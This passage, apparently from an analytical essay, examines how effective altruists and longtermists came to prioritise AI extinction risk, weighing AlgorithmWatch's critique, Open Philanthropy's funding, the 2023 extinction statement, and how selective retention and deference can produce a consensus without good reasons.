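AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems, makes a case less about motives. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to treating AGI as inevitable. If people assume that superintelligence is coming, they ask how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it and who should decide. Bostrom has encouraged this assumption. Gleiberman quotes him as saying in 2018 that, barring some cataclysm, superintelligence "will happen".

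Loi and his co-authors also argue that expected-value calculations favour dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains, such as a company losing control of an AI and everyone dying. They say a longer chain, in which human-rights abuses weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any serious threat, is about as plausible a route to collapse but gets far less attention. They admit that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

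They cite two pieces of evidence of outsized resources: the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and a fellowship it funded that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the movement had access to people in power, but it doesn't show that the movement changed Heinrich's mind. The $336 million is outsized only if groups concerned with discrimination, workers and privacy receive much less.

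The charge of determinism fits some longtermists much better than others. Loi and colleagues quote MacAskill and Moorhouse on the "tempting plan" of aligning a superintelligence and leaving other problems to it, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this plan would fail for many of those problems. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent superintelligence altogether, which makes sense only if governments are able to prevent it. Their demand also weakens the claim that longtermist worries are harmless to business, since a company that complied would lose its most valuable product.

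### Agreement from outside

People outside effective altruism have long worried about superintelligence, which weakens the charge of insularity. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote about keeping a superintelligent machine under control. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek drew wide attention to the dangers of AI in an April 2014 article with Stuart Russell. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had made their reputations independently of the movement and had shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks.

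These people were not entirely independent of it, however. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others. Open Philanthropy later gave $5.5 million to launch Russell's research centre at Berkeley, although that money can't explain what he had said in 2014. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, had also received money from effective altruist funders. Signatories still had to decide for themselves whether they agreed, and Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio, publicly dismissed such fears.

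People also sometimes claim that the statement supports more than it does. It listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without ranking it above them, and made no appeal to future generations. It is good evidence that a reasonable expert can take the danger seriously without being a longtermist, but it is not evidence that AI deserves six times as much of a donor's money as biosecurity.

### How a consensus can form without good reasons

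Longtermists can fairly reply that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Anyone can check Bostrom's arithmetic, and if it is sound, it doesn't matter that he was a transhumanist or who funded him. But much of the case for prioritising AI risk consists of judgements that nobody can check, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how much another million dollars would reduce the risk. Readers have to rely partly on the people making those judgements, so it matters how those people came to agree.

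The converts are the best evidence that argument contributed to the turn to AI. Karnofsky was a funder, so nobody could reward him with a grant for agreeing. But looking only at converts misses the people who heard the same arguments, were not convinced and left. Singer is a visible example of someone who was not convinced. He shares the movement's impartial ethics and co-wrote the essay on extinction, yet he has grown more critical of longtermism as it has spread. He thinks that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the future.

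A minority view can become the majority view among a movement's most involved members without anyone changing their mind, if the people who hold it are more likely to become deeply involved. Suppose 1,000 people join and 150 of them (15%, the top of the range that the pseudonymous leader gave in 2011) already favour work on existential risk. If 60% of those 150 become deeply involved, but only 10% of the other 850 do, the core contains 90 people who favour that work, or 51%, and 85 who don't.

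The retention rates are invented, but the movement did recruit selectively. The Centre for Effective Altruism sought a wide audience in its early years but later concentrated on people already inclined towards its leaders' views. A 2017 survey found that newcomers favoured poverty relief and that AI was more popular among people who had been involved longer. The organisers took this to mean that people change their minds over time. Some surely do, but the same pattern would also appear if people who preferred poverty relief left. Surveys of leaders have a similar problem, because guests at the leaders' forum came disproportionately from organisations that already worked on catastrophic risks.

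Deference makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. One member wrote in 2020 that all the smart effective altruists he trusted seemed to be longtermists, and that he felt "a vague obligation to join in too". Suppose each person who independently reaches a conclusion doubles the odds that it is right. Ten such people raise the odds about a thousandfold, but if nine of them are copying the first, the odds only double.

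Money affects which arguments people hear. Gleiberman found that Open Philanthropy offered university lecturers roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to create and teach courses on effective altruism or longtermism, and that an essay contest offered students prizes of up to $15,000 for writing about Ord's *The Precipice*. This doesn't make Ord wrong, but it does mean that a bright teenager is much more likely to hear his case for worrying about AI than Crary's case against him.
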